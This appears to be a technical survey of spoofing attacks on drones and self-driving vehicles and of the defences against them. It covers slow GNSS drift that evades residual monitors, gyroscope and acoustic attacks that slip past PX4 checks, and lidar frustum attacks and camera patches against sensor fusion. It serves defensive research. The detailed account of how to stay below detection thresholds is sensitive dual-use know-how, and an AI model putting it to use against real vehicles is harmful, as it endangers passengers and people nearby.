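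Many filters also use GNSS to estimate the constant errors of the accelerometers and gyroscopes, which may help the attacker further. If the false position drifts smoothly, the filter can treat the mismatch as an inertial sensor error and correct the inertial readings to fit the false position. This reduces the residual even though the position error is growing.

*Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) measured this limit on simulated drones, with ten runs at each of three drift speeds. A monitor that smoothed the filter's residuals detected all ten attacks at 1 centimetre per second, but only one in ten at each of the slower speeds, 0.5 and 0.25 centimetres per second. Its threshold allowed false alarms in 5% of normal runs, so one detection in ten is barely better than chance. A check against an absolute position reference detected every attack. Ten runs per speed are too few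 for precise rates, but the results fit the pattern in the calculation above.

Monitors that predict a vehicle's motion can also be too inaccurate to detect attacks on cars. When Shen and colleagues tested LD³, they also tried SAVIOR, a detector for drones and small rovers that predicts position from the control commands. It did only slightly better than guessing. On one city recording, its model of the car's motion was off by an average of more than a metre within a second, and a smaller error can drive a car off a local road. SAVIOR had worked on drones, but those attacks moved them by about 50 metres.

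*High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that recent designs use neural networks to predict a car's motion from its speed, steering and IMU data. A more accurate prediction allows a narrower gate. But speed and steering sensors measure only motion, so the car still needs another source of absolute position to correct a slow drift.

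### Integrity checks inside the receiver

A satellite receiver can also check its signals against one another, as aviation receivers do with receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). The receiver uses its apparent distance to each satellite to calculate its three position coordinates and its clock error. Solving for these four unknowns requires at least four satellites. With a fifth, the receiver can check whether all the distances fit a single position, and so detect one bad signal. With a sixth, it can usually identify the bad signal and exclude it.

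With *n* satellites, where *n* is more than four, the receiver finds the position that fits all the distances best, squares the remaining errors, divides each by its variance and adds them up. It then compares the total with a chi-squared threshold for *n* − 4 degrees of freedom. With eight satellites, a threshold of 9.488 lets 95% of genuine signals pass. Aviation uses a higher threshold, because a crew could not work with a system that raised a false alarm 5% of the time.

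RAIM works against a single faulty satellite and against an attacker who forges only some of the signals. An attacker who forges all of them can make every distance fit the same false position, so the remaining errors are small and RAIM does not detect the attack.

The receiver can close part of this gap by adding a prediction from inertial sensors to the calculation, because false distances that agree with one another may still conflict with the aircraft's measured motion. *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* (2025) cites work on this combination and on other position references, such as 5G base stations. Slow drift is still hard to detect with inertial sensors because their prediction becomes less certain over time. A base station's known location stays fixed, but the robot has to be within range, and an attacker may be able to forge the station's signal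 too.

### When false GNSS data corrupts the backup

An aircraft's flight computer usually takes its position from GPS first. According to *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025), it uses the inertial reference system and ground radio beacons when GPS is unavailable. The inertial reference system calculates position from gyroscopes and accelerometers, so it is a good backup against jamming as long as the aircraft has not already fed it false positions.

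Many modern inertial units take in GPS data. Honeywell Aerospace, a manufacturer, says a hybrid inertial reference blends inertial and GPS data to remove errors from both. GPS corrects the drift that builds up in the inertial position over several hours. During a spoofing attack, the same correction can carry the false position into the inertial unit.

AIN's *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Events Present Growing Danger* (2024) quotes a statement from OpsGroup, a membership organisation for pilots and other flight operations staff, that in the worst cases the inertial reference failed and aircraft lost all onboard navigation. Crews then needed air traffic controllers to give them headings. In other cases, aircraft drifted off their routes towards hostile airspace without anyone on board noticing. These operational reports from flight crews show that the failure happens, but not how often or in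 exactly which units.

The false position can also outlast the attack. An inertial reference may keep reporting a wrong position after genuine GPS returns, until someone realigns it, according to the technology blog techntrek's (2026) account of a guide from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The US business aviation association, NBAA (2026), announced a heavily revised version of the guide in March 2026. According to AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release*, the new version still warns that effects can persist after an aircraft leaves the affected area, and advises crews to compare their position with sources other than GNSS.

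The GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024), an aviation industry group, tells crews to find out whether their aircraft has a standalone or hybrid inertial reference. It gives the Boeing 787 and Gulfstream G650 as examples of aircraft with hybrid units. A standalone unit drifts more than a hybrid one, but GNSS spoofing cannot change the position it calculates.

A robot designer can get the same protection by running a second inertial calculation without GNSS corrections. This calculation can use the same IMU, so it adds only some computing. When the robot detects spoofing, it can switch to this calculation, which contains no false GNSS data. The method is most useful with good inertial sensors. With the accelerometer in the earlier example, the second calculation would be 18 metres off after a minute, so the robot would have to restart it regularly from a position confirmed by other means.

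### Detection on recorded drone flights

Small drones usually carry cheap inertial sensors, and many have no lidar or detailed map to check GNSS against. Researchers at East Texas A&M University therefore tested whether a neural network could recognise spoofing from the way a drone moves. They used a public dataset of 96 real flights, 42 normal and 54 under controlled spoofing (Harrison, 2026, *Researchers test AI to detect GPS spoofing in drones*). Some attacks gave the drone a fixed false location, and others gave it false coordinates that changed over time.

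The researchers compared eight models on 22 complete flights that they had kept out of training. Short sequences from one flight resemble each other, so a model tested on flights it had trained on would look better than it was. The best models had already trained on large collections of other time-series data. One of these, Chronos, scored 97.5% when given ten consecutive readings. The score combines the share of abnormal sequences that the model detected with the share of its alarms that were correct.

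This is stronger evidence than a simulation, since real flights include wind, vibration and sensor noise. But the test set is small, and one flight makes up almost 5% of it. More than half of the flights in the dataset were under attack, whereas a drone in normal service would rarely be spoofed. In normal service, a larger share of the model's alarms would therefore be false, because it would have many more normal sequences to misclassify.

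The dataset also existed before the detector, so none of its attacks could have been designed to evade it. The models used no GPS readings, only data on the drone's speed, direction and timing, so they can detect spoofing only after it has changed how the drone flies. A false position that drifts by half a centimetre a second would change the flight very little, and the reported score does not separate slow attacks from fast ones. The team has so far analysed only recorded flights and plans to test the check on a drone in flight.

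## Checking motion and attitude sensors

Inertial sensors can help a drone detect a false satellite position, but an attacker can spoof them too. The drone also depends on them more immediately, because it uses them to estimate its attitude (its tilt and heading), and an error in the tilt estimate makes it slide sideways within seconds.

### How three sensors give tilt and heading

Adding up a gyroscope's readings gives an angle that follows quick movements well, but any constant error adds up too. An error of 1 degree per second makes the angle 10 degrees wrong after ten seconds.

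Two other sensors limit this drift. An accelerometer shows which way is down as long as the drone is not accelerating, and a magnetometer shows the direction of magnetic north. Neither error builds up over time, but vibration disturbs the accelerometer, and motors and metal disturb the magnetometer. Fusion software therefore follows the gyroscope from moment to moment and pulls the result slowly towards the other two sensors. The simplest version, a complementary filter, updates the tilt like this:

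new *θ* = *θ* + Δ*t* × (*ω* + (*α* − *θ*)/*τ*)

Here *θ* is the fused tilt, *ω* is the gyroscope's rate, *α* is the accelerometer's tilt estimate and Δ*t* is the time step. The time constant *τ* sets how slowly the accelerometer corrects the fused estimate. A Kalman filter works on a similar principle but adjusts the strength of the correction as it runs.

Suppose a hovering drone's gyroscope has an error of 1 degree per second, *τ* is 2 seconds, and the accelerometer's tilt reading is correct. The controller tries to keep the fused tilt at zero, so it rotates the drone against the false motion. As the real tilt grows, the accelerometer's correction also grows, until it cancels the gyroscope's error at a tilt of 1 × 2 = 2 degrees.

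A tilt of 2 degrees accelerates the drone sideways at 9.81 × sin 2°, or about 0.34 metres per second squared. Ignoring drag and any correction from the position controller, a drone that starts from rest at this tilt moves ½ × 0.34 × 10² ≈ 17 metres in ten seconds. In the first ten seconds after the gyroscope error begins, the drone moves about 12 metres, because the tilt is still building up. Without the accelerometer, the tilt would reach 10 degrees in those ten seconds and the drone would move about 29 metres.

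A shorter time constant reduces the effect of a false gyroscope but gives a false accelerometer more influence:

| Time constant *τ* | Tilt caused by a gyroscope error of 1° per second | Time for a 5° accelerometer error to shift the estimate by 2.5° |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.5° | 0.35 s |
| 2 s | 2° | 1.4 s |
| 20 s | 20° | 14 s |

No setting protects against both errors, so the designer has to decide which sensor an attacker is more likely to reach.

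### Which sensor controls the drone

In *Sensor Con-Fusion* (2018), Nashimoto and colleagues studied units that use a Kalman filter to fuse readings from a gyroscope, an accelerometer and a magnetometer. According to Xiao and colleagues, the study found that spoofing a single sensor can falsify the fused attitude if that sensor dominates. Which sensor dominates depends on the noise. According to Han and Kim's summary of the study in *Blind Spot in Sensor Fusion* (2026), when noise was low, the filter gave heavy weight to the accelerometer and magnetometer and suppressed a false gyroscope reading.

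Nashimoto and colleagues analysed the attitude unit on its own, where the gyroscope looks like the least useful target. In a complete drone, though, the gyroscope reading also takes a faster route to the motors. Han and Kim traced this route in PX4 and ArduPilot, another widely used open-source flight program. The innermost controller compares each gyroscope reading with the commanded rate of turn as soon as the reading arrives. The software first subtracts an estimate of the gyroscope's constant error, but the Kalman filter publishes that estimate only once a second and needs GPS readings to update it.

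To measure the delay, they added a constant error of 3.4 degrees per second to the gyroscope readings of a simulated drone hovering under PX4 control. For comparison, they added an accelerometer error that matched the sideways acceleration produced by the first second of the gyroscope error. They ran each test 50 times.

| Average result | False gyroscope | False accelerometer |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the filter began to correct the error | 2.46 s | 0.14 s |
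| Largest position error | 404.5 m | 2.2 m |
| Time until the largest position error | 49 s | 3 s |

The filter corrects the accelerometer quickly because it can compare the accelerometer's readings directly with GPS measurements of the drone's speed. It has no second measurement of the rate of turn, so GPS can reveal the false rate only after it has caused a wrong tilt, then a wrong speed and position. More frequent GPS readings would probably help little, since the simulated receiver already delivered 20 a second, compared with 5 to 10 on a typical drone.

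The tilt did not settle as it did in the worked example. It was 3.3 degrees after one second, almost zero after three, 9.7 degrees after five and 38 degrees after nine. The false rate alone would produce a tilt of about 31 degrees in nine seconds, so the drone's other control loops must have added to it.

The accelerometer did not stop this partly because it measures only the forces on the drone other than gravity. In flight, the main one is rotor thrust, which points along the drone's vertical axis even when the drone is tilted. A drone sliding sideways therefore gives almost the same accelerometer reading as a level one until air resistance builds up. The 2 degrees in the example is a favourable case because it assumes that the accelerometer gives the correct tilt.

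In 2019, Mitsubishi Electric demonstrated an attack detector on a small drone, according to IEEE Spectrum. The detector compares combined accelerometer and magnetometer data with gyroscope data. The two normally agree closely. But this comparison can miss an attack in which a false gyroscope rate makes the drone slide sideways, because the gyroscope can report no rotation while the accelerometer reports no tilt.

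The magnetometer could provide better evidence because the Earth's magnetic field slopes steeply into the ground at most latitudes, so tilting the drone changes the field's direction relative to the sensor. Flight software that uses the magnetometer only for heading doesn't use much of this information. Checking the field's full direction could reveal a false tilt, except when the drone rotates around that direction or flies near metal that distorts the field.

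In their vehicle survey, Zhang and colleagues warn that fooling one component does not necessarily harm the vehicle. The gyroscope results show that a filter may suppress a false reading while the same reading reaches the motors by another route, so protecting one component does not guarantee safety.

Han and Kim also showed that an attacker could use this delay to steer a drone. The filter eventually estimates a constant false rate and subtracts it, so they trained a neural network to vary the rate during the flight. In 85.1% of 1,200 simulated attempts, the network steered a drone that started 220 metres away into a circle with a 10-metre radius. They then repeated the attack on real drones with a target 50 metres away, and all seven flights reached it.

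In the real flights, Han and Kim inserted the false rates in software and gave the network the drone's position. The flights are good evidence of how a drone reacts to false gyroscope readings, but they do not show that someone on the ground could produce the signal. As physical evidence, Han and Kim cite an experiment in which Gao and colleagues kept a false rate of 5 degrees per second on a flying drone's gyroscope, but that attack required a device attached to the drone.

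### Sound and the 5-hertz limit

Most sound attacks on gyroscopes make the sensor resonate, which adds an oscillation to its reading instead of a steady error. Jeong and colleagues found that this resonance alone usually does not make a drone crash, contrary to the view that the 2015 study *Rocking Drones* helped establish. They simulated a hovering drone running PX4 and added oscillations of up to about 230 degrees per second to its gyroscope reading. In most runs, the drone kept flying with slight vibrations.

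A fast oscillation changes direction before it adds up to a large angle. If the angular rate oscillates with amplitude *A* and frequency *f*, the angle oscillates with amplitude *A*/(2π*f*). For a rate amplitude of 230 degrees per second, the angle's amplitude is about 37 degrees at 1 hertz but less than 0.4 degrees at 100 hertz. PX4 also filtered out most of the signal above 30 hertz. When Jeong and colleagues switched this filter off, only oscillations below about 5 hertz made the drone crash.

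They then ran the same flight software on a real flight-control board connected to the simulator, a method called hardware-in-the-loop testing. This time, the drone crashed in every test. When the accelerometer reading oscillated, most drones also survived in pure software, but all crashed with the real board.

The cause was sampling jitter, small variations in the time between readings. PX4 was meant to read the sensor every 4 milliseconds. In pure software the interval hardly varied, but on the board it had a standard deviation of 0.46 milliseconds. A vibration of 5,100 hertz completes more than two cycles in 0.46 milliseconds, so each reading falls at an almost unpredictable point in the cycle.

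With perfect timing, aliasing would turn this vibration into a clean 100-hertz oscillation, which the drone can ignore. Jitter instead spreads it into noise between 0 and 125 hertz. If the noise spreads evenly, 4% of its power falls below 5 hertz, and this part has a fifth of the original amplitude. The 30-hertz filter cannot remove it without also removing the drone's real movements.

The 5-hertz limit is therefore correct for a signal that reaches the controller as a clean oscillation, but a real drone may still be vulnerable to sound. A designer who tests only in software may conclude that the drone is safe when the finished hardware would crash. The vibration can also alias to a low frequency without any jitter. When Jeong and colleagues exposed six IMU models to sound, the strongest resonance of one model appeared in its output as a 0.9-hertz oscillation.

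Jitter is also a problem for randomised sampling, described earlier as a way to prevent a steady false reading. Jeong and colleagues warn that the resulting noise makes a drone more vulnerable to jamming, even if the method prevents spoofing.

### Comparing the robot with a model of itself

A robot can also check its sensors against the motion its commands should produce. If the flight software orders a drone to roll by 10 degrees, the drone's mass, motors and control program determine how the roll should develop. Choi and colleagues (2018) used a linear model of the vehicle to find such relationships, which they call control invariants. Xiao and colleagues describe the method as an advanced form of anomaly detection, because a closed-loop system's next measurement depends largely on its previous actions.

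A designer can fit such a model to recordings of normal flight. During operation, the software adds up the residuals over a short period, which prevents a single noisy reading from raising an alarm but also delays detection.

Suppose the check averages the difference over the last two seconds and raises an alarm at 5 degrees. A sudden, constant difference of 20 degrees raises the alarm after half a second, and one of 10 degrees takes a full second. A difference of 4 degrees never raises it. Lowering the threshold would catch smaller attacks, but gusts would cause more false alarms because the model does not include wind.

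A linear model becomes inaccurate when the robot moves far from the conditions the designer fitted the model to. For example, a linear model of a drone near hover ignores the loss of lift when the drone tilts. At 30 degrees, the upward part of the thrust is 13% smaller than when the drone is level. The threshold has to allow for this error, which also lets an attacker introduce larger false readings without being detected.

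SAVIOR (Quinonez and colleagues, 2020) addressed the problem with nonlinear invariants and a more efficient detection algorithm. A better model permits a lower threshold, but only for vehicles it describes accurately. In the car test described in the previous section, SAVIOR did only slightly better than guessing.

The 2026 gyroscope attacks show that an attacker can do a lot without reaching the detection threshold. A control-invariant detector caught only 24% of the attacks Han and Kim tested it on. PX4's built-in check for a faulty gyroscope caught none, and PX4's other emergency checks caught 20.3%. The gyroscope check triggers at an estimated error of 8.6 degrees per second, two and a half times the largest false rotation rate in the attack. No emergency check triggered on the real flights.

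The feedback loop probably explains this. When the gyroscope starts reporting a false rotation rate, the controller rotates the drone until the reading returns to zero. The reported motion then matches the command to hover, although the drone is turning. The motor commands also show little sign of the problem, because a steady rotation needs almost no turning force once it has started. A check that relies on the reported rate and tilt therefore finds no mismatch with the model's predictions.

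Comparing the motor commands with GPS speed can help reveal a false tilt reading. If the software estimates that the drone is level but its sideways speed keeps rising, either the estimate is wrong or something, such as wind, is pushing the drone. The check must still distinguish between these causes, and it cannot detect a false tilt until the speed has changed measurably.

### Several IMUs and other measures of rotation

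Software can compare a gyroscope directly with a second gyroscope, but not with GPS. If one gyroscope reads 3.4 degrees per second and the other reads zero, a threshold of 1 degree per second detects the difference at the first reading. To correct the error, the software needs a third gyroscope so that it can use the middle value. If a motionless drone's gyroscopes read −0.2, 0.1 and 3.4 degrees per second, the middle value is 0.1, whereas the average is 1.1, which would still tilt the drone.

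With several IMUs, PX4 and ArduPilot can run a separate Kalman filter for each one and fly on the filter that best fits the other sensors, rather than simply taking a majority vote. This works well when an IMU fails outright or vibrates badly. During a steady gyroscope attack, though, the fit to GPS may take seconds to worsen, so the designer should also compare the gyroscopes directly.

The comparison needs at least one gyroscope that the attack does not affect, and using two different models may not provide one. Jeong and colleagues measured the resonance of both IMUs on a Pixhawk flight-control board and found frequencies only about 1% apart, although the IMUs were different models from the same manufacturer. Across all six models in the study, the frequencies lay within 2% of each other. A different part number is therefore poor evidence of independence, but the researchers tuned the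 sound to each model separately, so the measurements do not show that one tone would fully disturb two of them.

Comparing the Pixhawk's two IMUs would probably reveal a sound attack, though not the correct rotation rate. Their strongest resonances appeared as oscillations of about 206 and 20 hertz, with peaks of 109 and 53 degrees per second. *A Survey on Sensor- and Communication-Based Issues of Autonomous UAVs* (Mykytyn, Brzozowski and colleagues, 2024) argues that spoofing every sensor defeats redundancy checks because the readings will be identical. For sound attacks, this is too pessimistic about detection.

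Mykytyn and colleagues point out that spare hardware is sometimes too large or too expensive for a drone. An IMU chip is small, but Xiao and colleagues note that adding another requires changes to the circuit board and the flight-control algorithms.

Ground robots often already have another way to measure their rate of turn. A wheeled robot can calculate it by dividing the difference in speed between its left and right wheels by the distance between them. If the wheels are half a metre apart, a turn of 1 degree per second makes one side move about 9 millimetres per second faster than the other. Wheel slip produces a false difference, so the gate must be wider on loose ground.

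A legged robot can check its motion sensors against its joint angles. While at least three feet that are not in a straight line stay planted, the joint angles show how the body moves relative to the ground. If the body really rolls at 3.4 degrees per second and the feet are 40 centimetres apart, one side rises about 2.4 centimetres relative to the other within a second, which the joint sensors should detect easily. The comparison is less reliable when a foot slips, the ground gives way or the robot runs with all its feet in the air. The attack tests in this section used drones, so they provide no detection rate for legged robots.

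### Recovering the gyroscope signal

Some methods try to reconstruct the correct reading so the robot can keep operating. One approach replaces the suspect sensor's reading with a prediction from other sensors or a model of the robot. The prediction soon drifts because its errors accumulate. Jeong and colleagues report that earlier recovery methods lasted only a few seconds, and that the leading one needed other sensors that the attack had not affected.

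Their own method, UnRocker, instead tries to clean the affected signal with a denoising autoencoder, a neural network trained to recover a clean signal from a noisy one. This approach follows from the sampling result, because jitter makes the resonance look like noise added to the drone's real motion. UnRocker needs no additional sensor and is meant to keep working during a long attack on all the inertial sensors at once. The researchers tested a prototype in several flight scenarios and on signals from physical sensors, and published the code and data.

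UnRocker is better suited to the noise attack it was designed for than to a steady false rotation rate. Noise changes from one reading to the next in ways that real flight does not, and the network can use this difference to recognise the attack. A constant error of a few degrees per second looks like a slow turn. A network that receives only the affected inertial signals has no obvious way to distinguish the two, and if it removed every slow turn, it would also remove the drone's real ones.

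## Combining cameras, lidar and radar to detect objects

Besides its own position and attitude, a vehicle needs to know what is in its way. Most self-driving vehicles detect objects with cameras, which record colour and texture but not distance, and lidar, which measures distance but not colour. Many also carry radar, which measures distance and speed with radio waves and keeps working in fog and rain. *Navigating Threats*, a survey of attacks on lidar (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024), reports that designs combining these sensors assume at least one of them will provide reliable information under most conditions. Whether that sensor can override one giving false data depends on how the software combines them.

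### Early, intermediate and late fusion

Early fusion combines the sensors' data before the software recognises any objects. For example, the software can project each lidar point onto the camera image and give it the colour of the matching pixel. A single neural network then detects objects in the coloured points.

Intermediate fusion first runs each sensor's data through its own network. These networks output features, which are numbers that represent patterns such as edges and surfaces. Many designs place the camera and lidar features on one grid that shows the scene from above, and another network finds objects in that grid. In other designs, the network learns which camera features belong with which lidar features.

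Late fusion runs a complete object detector for each sensor and combines the resulting lists. Khan, Islam and Hasan describe matching the lists by projecting the lidar's box around an object onto the image and measuring its overlap with the camera's box. The score is the area the two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together. If both boxes are 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and one is 20 pixels further to the right, they share 4,000 of 6,000 pixels and score 0.67. With a threshold of 0.5, the software would treat them as the same object.

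Disagreements between sensors are easiest to see in late fusion, because each sensor has its own list of detected objects and an object may appear in one list but not another. Early and intermediate fusion produce only one combined list, which does not show whether the sensors agreed. A designer can still compare the sensors by running a separate detector for each one alongside the fused detector, but this takes more computing power.

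Late fusion with fixed rules is also easier to debug, as Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, and it lets developers replace one sensor's detector or add safety rules. The versions of Apollo and Autoware they studied both used it. Neural networks that combine the data earlier can be more accurate, and Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) report in *Fusion is Not Enough* that recent designs mainly combine features. They count this as early fusion, using the term more broadly than this report does.

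### Choosing a rule for disagreements

With late fusion, the designer has to decide whether the vehicle should treat an object as real when only one sensor reports it. As a hypothetical example, suppose an attacker targets both the camera and the lidar, and each attack succeeds or fails independently of the other. The attacker creates a false object with probability 0.05 on the camera and 0.6 on the lidar, and hides a real one with probability 0.1 on the camera and 0.5 on the lidar.

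If the software requires both sensors to report an object, a false object appears only if both attacks succeed, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. But a real object is hidden if either sensor misses it, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. If the software accepts a report from either sensor, the probabilities are 1 − 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.62 for a false object and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for a hidden one.

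| Rule | False object accepted | Real object missed |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Lidar alone | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Both sensors must report it | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| Either sensor is enough | 0.62 | 0.05 |

Accepting a detection from either sensor reduces missed objects but makes false detections much more likely, so it makes sense where missing a pedestrian is the main danger. Requiring both sensors to agree has the opposite effect and is better where the main danger is needless braking.

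A third sensor allows a majority vote. If the same attacker can make a radar report a false object or miss a real one, each with probability 0.2, a two-of-three vote makes each error with a probability of about 0.15. The camera alone makes both errors less often, because the lidar and the radar are easier to fool and can together outvote it. The vote works much better against an attacker who can reach only the lidar, because the camera and the radar outvote the lidar unless one of them makes an ordinary mistake.

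All these figures depend on the attacks being independent. If a single cause has a 0.5 probability of hiding an object from both the camera and the lidar, accepting a detection from either sensor no longer helps, and the probability of missing the object rises from 0.05 to 0.5. Most published attacks on fusion rely on a shared cause like this.

### Simple lidar spoofing and the frustum attack

In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested fusion against an attacker who can add false points to the lidar data but cannot affect the camera and knows nothing about the vehicle's detection software. They used recorded scenes from KITTI, a public driving dataset, and added up to 200 false points per scene, a number achieved in earlier laboratory work.

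The first attack placed the points in the shape of a car without regard to what the camera showed. This simple attack generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of the four fusion detectors tested, and less than 1% against some. The camera showed no car at the false location, so the software rejected the points.

The fourth detector, EPNET, stayed vulnerable. Nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack, and it produced more than twice as many false detections as AVOD, one of the three resistant detectors. Hallyburton and colleagues think this tendency toward false detections explains EPNET's vulnerability. Designers should therefore measure how often a detector makes false detections without an attack before relying on it to reject spoofed objects.

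Their second attack keeps the lidar and the camera consistent. A single camera shows an object's direction but not its distance, so a car 1.8 metres wide and 20 metres away looks as wide as an object 3.6 metres wide and 40 metres away. Lines drawn from the camera through the corners of the car's box in the image and on into the distance enclose a widening pyramid. The part of the pyramid beyond the image is called a frustum, and everything inside it appears within the car's box.

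The frustum attack places false lidar points inside this region, nearer or further away than the real car. When the software projects these points onto the image, they land on the car, so they seem to match the camera's detection of it. The overlap test described above cannot reveal the error because it compares only positions in the image, not distances.

The attack can make the vehicle detect an extra object, miss the real one, or place the real one at the wrong distance. In one example, a car had 238 real points on it, but 20 false points made the detector report the car only at the false location.

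Hallyburton and colleagues tested seven detectors, three using lidar alone and four using fusion, on more than 75 million combinations of target vehicle, number of points and distance. For real vehicles 15 to 40 metres away, they found a combination that created a false object in nearly 100% of cases with every detector. At 35 metres, they could make about half of the real vehicles disappear from every detector except EPNET.

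These percentages count a vehicle as vulnerable if any of the tested combinations worked, so they are best cases for the attacker and not directly comparable with the 5% for the simple attack. A real attacker would not know in advance which combination to use, though the researchers found that success varied little with the exact arrangement of the points.

The physical evidence is much more limited. In a test with real equipment, the researchers moved false points to different distances in line with a parked car, while the attacking device and the victim's lidar stood still. In another test, the car between them moved. The researchers did not show that the attack works when the victim's lidar is moving, which would require the device to keep aiming at it. Pulse coding in newer lidars would also make the attack harder.

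### One object that both sensors miss

Cao and colleagues fooled the camera and the lidar together with a physical adversarial object, which is a different attack from sensor spoofing. An object's shape affects both its lidar points and its appearance in an image, so they altered the shapes of ordinary objects until neither detector recognised them.

The researchers had full knowledge of the detection software and tested four combinations of camera and lidar detectors from Apollo and Autoware. They counted an attack as successful only if both detectors missed the object, so accepting a report from either sensor would not have helped. When they added the altered objects to 100 recorded scenes, the detectors missed every traffic cone and bench, and missed a toy car in 91% to 97% of scenes. Random changes of a similar size hid a cone in only 8% of scenes, so ordinary wear would rarely have the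 same effect.

Cao and colleagues ran smaller tests with real objects. In one, which used lidar but no camera, they drove a car around a 3D-printed cube with 75-centimetre sides. The lidar detector recognised the cube in 1 of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for an ordinary box of the same size. To test both camera and lidar, they printed a cone at less than a sixth of its real size and placed it on a miniature road. Both detectors missed it at 18 of 20 positions, while they recognised an ordinary cone at 19.

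In a simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit an ordinary one. Together, the results are strong evidence that two kinds of sensor can share a weakness in their software. No test put a full-size object in front of a real moving car with both sensors working.

Radar does not necessarily close this gap. In *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (2024), Zhu, Miao and colleagues used one type of object against camera, lidar and radar at once. In experiments on a real test vehicle, two such objects were enough to hide another vehicle. Khan, Islam and Hasan cite the work as evidence that an attacker can bypass redundancy checks across all three sensors.

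### Attacking learned fusion through the camera

An attacker may be able to fool a detector that combines camera and lidar data without affecting the lidar. Cheng and colleagues designed printed patches that change only the camera image and tested them against six such detectors, all of which use neural networks to combine the data. False camera features can spread through the combined network and change the result even when the lidar data is correct. They used the networks' own calculations to design the patches, so they assumed an attacker with access to the model or a close copy.

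The first step was to find the parts of an image where changes most impaired detection. Four detectors were sensitive mainly to changes on the objects. The other two, both versions of BEVFusion, were sensitive to changes across the whole image, including the road.

This difference determined which patches worked. In recorded scenes from the nuScenes dataset, a patch on the road cut the mean average precision (here on a scale from 0 to 1) of one BEVFusion version from 0.824 to 0.353, and of the other from 0.886 to 0.553. The same kind of patch changed the scores of the other four models by at most 1.4%.

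Patches on an object worked against all six detectors. The detectors' average confidence in the targeted object fell from 0.728 to 0.156, while their detection of other objects hardly changed. A single patch could therefore hide one car without causing the widespread failures that might alert a monitor.

BEVFusion shows that a sensor's contribution to accuracy is a poor guide to the harm it can do. A patch seen only by the camera could cut the overall score by more than half, even though the timestamp tests described earlier, in which late camera data did little harm, suggest that the camera contributes little to accuracy. Late images are still ordinary images, whereas the patch produces features that the network has not learned to discount.

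In a physical test, Cheng and colleagues photographed pedestrians on a closed road, with and without a printed patch. They arranged the pedestrians to match 30 recorded frames, then replaced only the front camera image in each frame and kept the original lidar data. With the patch, the average confidence for the pedestrians fell from 0.672 to 0.217. The test did not include lidar scans of the patched scene or a car driving past the patch.

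Khan, Islam and Hasan simulated the opposite approach, in which an attacker deceives both sensors with separate signals. The attack is meant to combine an infrared laser aimed at the camera with false lidar points at the matching location. To simulate this, they pasted a picture of a pedestrian into a recorded image and added a pedestrian-shaped cluster of points to the lidar data. The detector reported the false pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the same scene.

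This is weak evidence about fusion. The paper shows one successful example and gives no success rate. It also calls the detector, PointPillars, a fusion model, although its background section lists PointPillars among the detectors that process lidar points. If the detector used only lidar points, the picture of the pedestrian did not affect the result. The paper acknowledges that the simulation leaves out weather, camera saturation, infrared filters and the timing of lidar pulses.

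### Checking whether an object is physically possible

Several defences check whether a detected object behaves like a solid one. They can work with any detector, including one that outputs a single fused list of objects.

A solid car blocks laser pulses, so the lidar should measure few points directly behind it. If many pulses seem to pass through a detected object, the object is probably fake. CARLO, a defence based on this occlusion rule, works well against simple fake objects close to the vehicle. It works less well further away, because an object three times as distant receives only about a ninth as many pulses. In Hallyburton and colleagues' tests, CARLO barely reduced the success of simple attacks at 30 metres on detectors that used only lidar.

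An attacker can also use the rule to hide real objects, such as a car, by adding false points behind them. The points make it look as if pulses had passed through the car, so CARLO discards it. In the same tests, this removed up to about 40% of real objects 50 metres away. A designer could reduce the danger by having the check lower an object's confidence score instead of deleting the object.

A solid object casts a lidar shadow, a region behind it where the lidar measures no ground. For a lidar mounted 2 metres high, a car 1.5 metres tall and 10 metres away hides the 30 metres of ground behind it. A phantom object on an open road casts no shadow, but one placed behind a real car lies in that car's shadow and so seems to cast its own.

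Hallyburton and colleagues rebuilt two defences, CARLO and Shadow-Catcher, and tested both against successful frustum attacks. Shadow-Catcher looks for missing or abnormal shadows. The table gives the results for the four fusion detectors.

| Detector | Attacks that still worked with CARLO | Attacks that still worked with Shadow-Catcher | Real objects wrongly rejected by Shadow-Catcher |
|---|---|---|---|
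| Frustum ConvNet | 100% | 80.7% | 70.3% |
| Frustum PointNet | 99.76% | 57.8% | 96.9% |
| AVOD | 100% | 84.9% | 72.9% |
| EPNET | 99.9% | 90.5% | 64.4% |

The rebuilt version of Shadow-Catcher rejected most real objects, so a vehicle could not safely use it. It also did worse than Shadow-Catcher's inventors had reported. According to Hallyburton and colleagues, the inventors had tuned their system on their test data and given it the true positions of objects, which a vehicle on the road does not know.

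The tests were limited to phantoms 5 to 16 metres behind the real car. CARLO might detect a phantom in front of the car more often, because the lidar normally has a clear view of that space and pulses that reach the car would have to pass through the phantom. A stricter check could also test whether the car should hide an object behind it from the lidar. This check would have to allow for pulses that pass over a low roof or through windows, since these can reach a real lorry behind the car.

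**Distance from the camera.** A frustum attack works because one camera does not measure distance. Two cameras side by side can estimate it from the shift of an object between their images. The distance error is about

*Z*² × *e* / (*f* × *B*),

where *Z* is the distance, *e* the error in matching the images, *f* the focal length in pixels and *B* the spacing of the cameras. With a matching error of half a pixel, a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a spacing of 0.3 metres, the estimate is wrong by about 0.7 metres at 20 metres and 6 metres at 60. The cameras could reveal a car displaced by 10 metres at close range, but would give much weaker evidence at long range.

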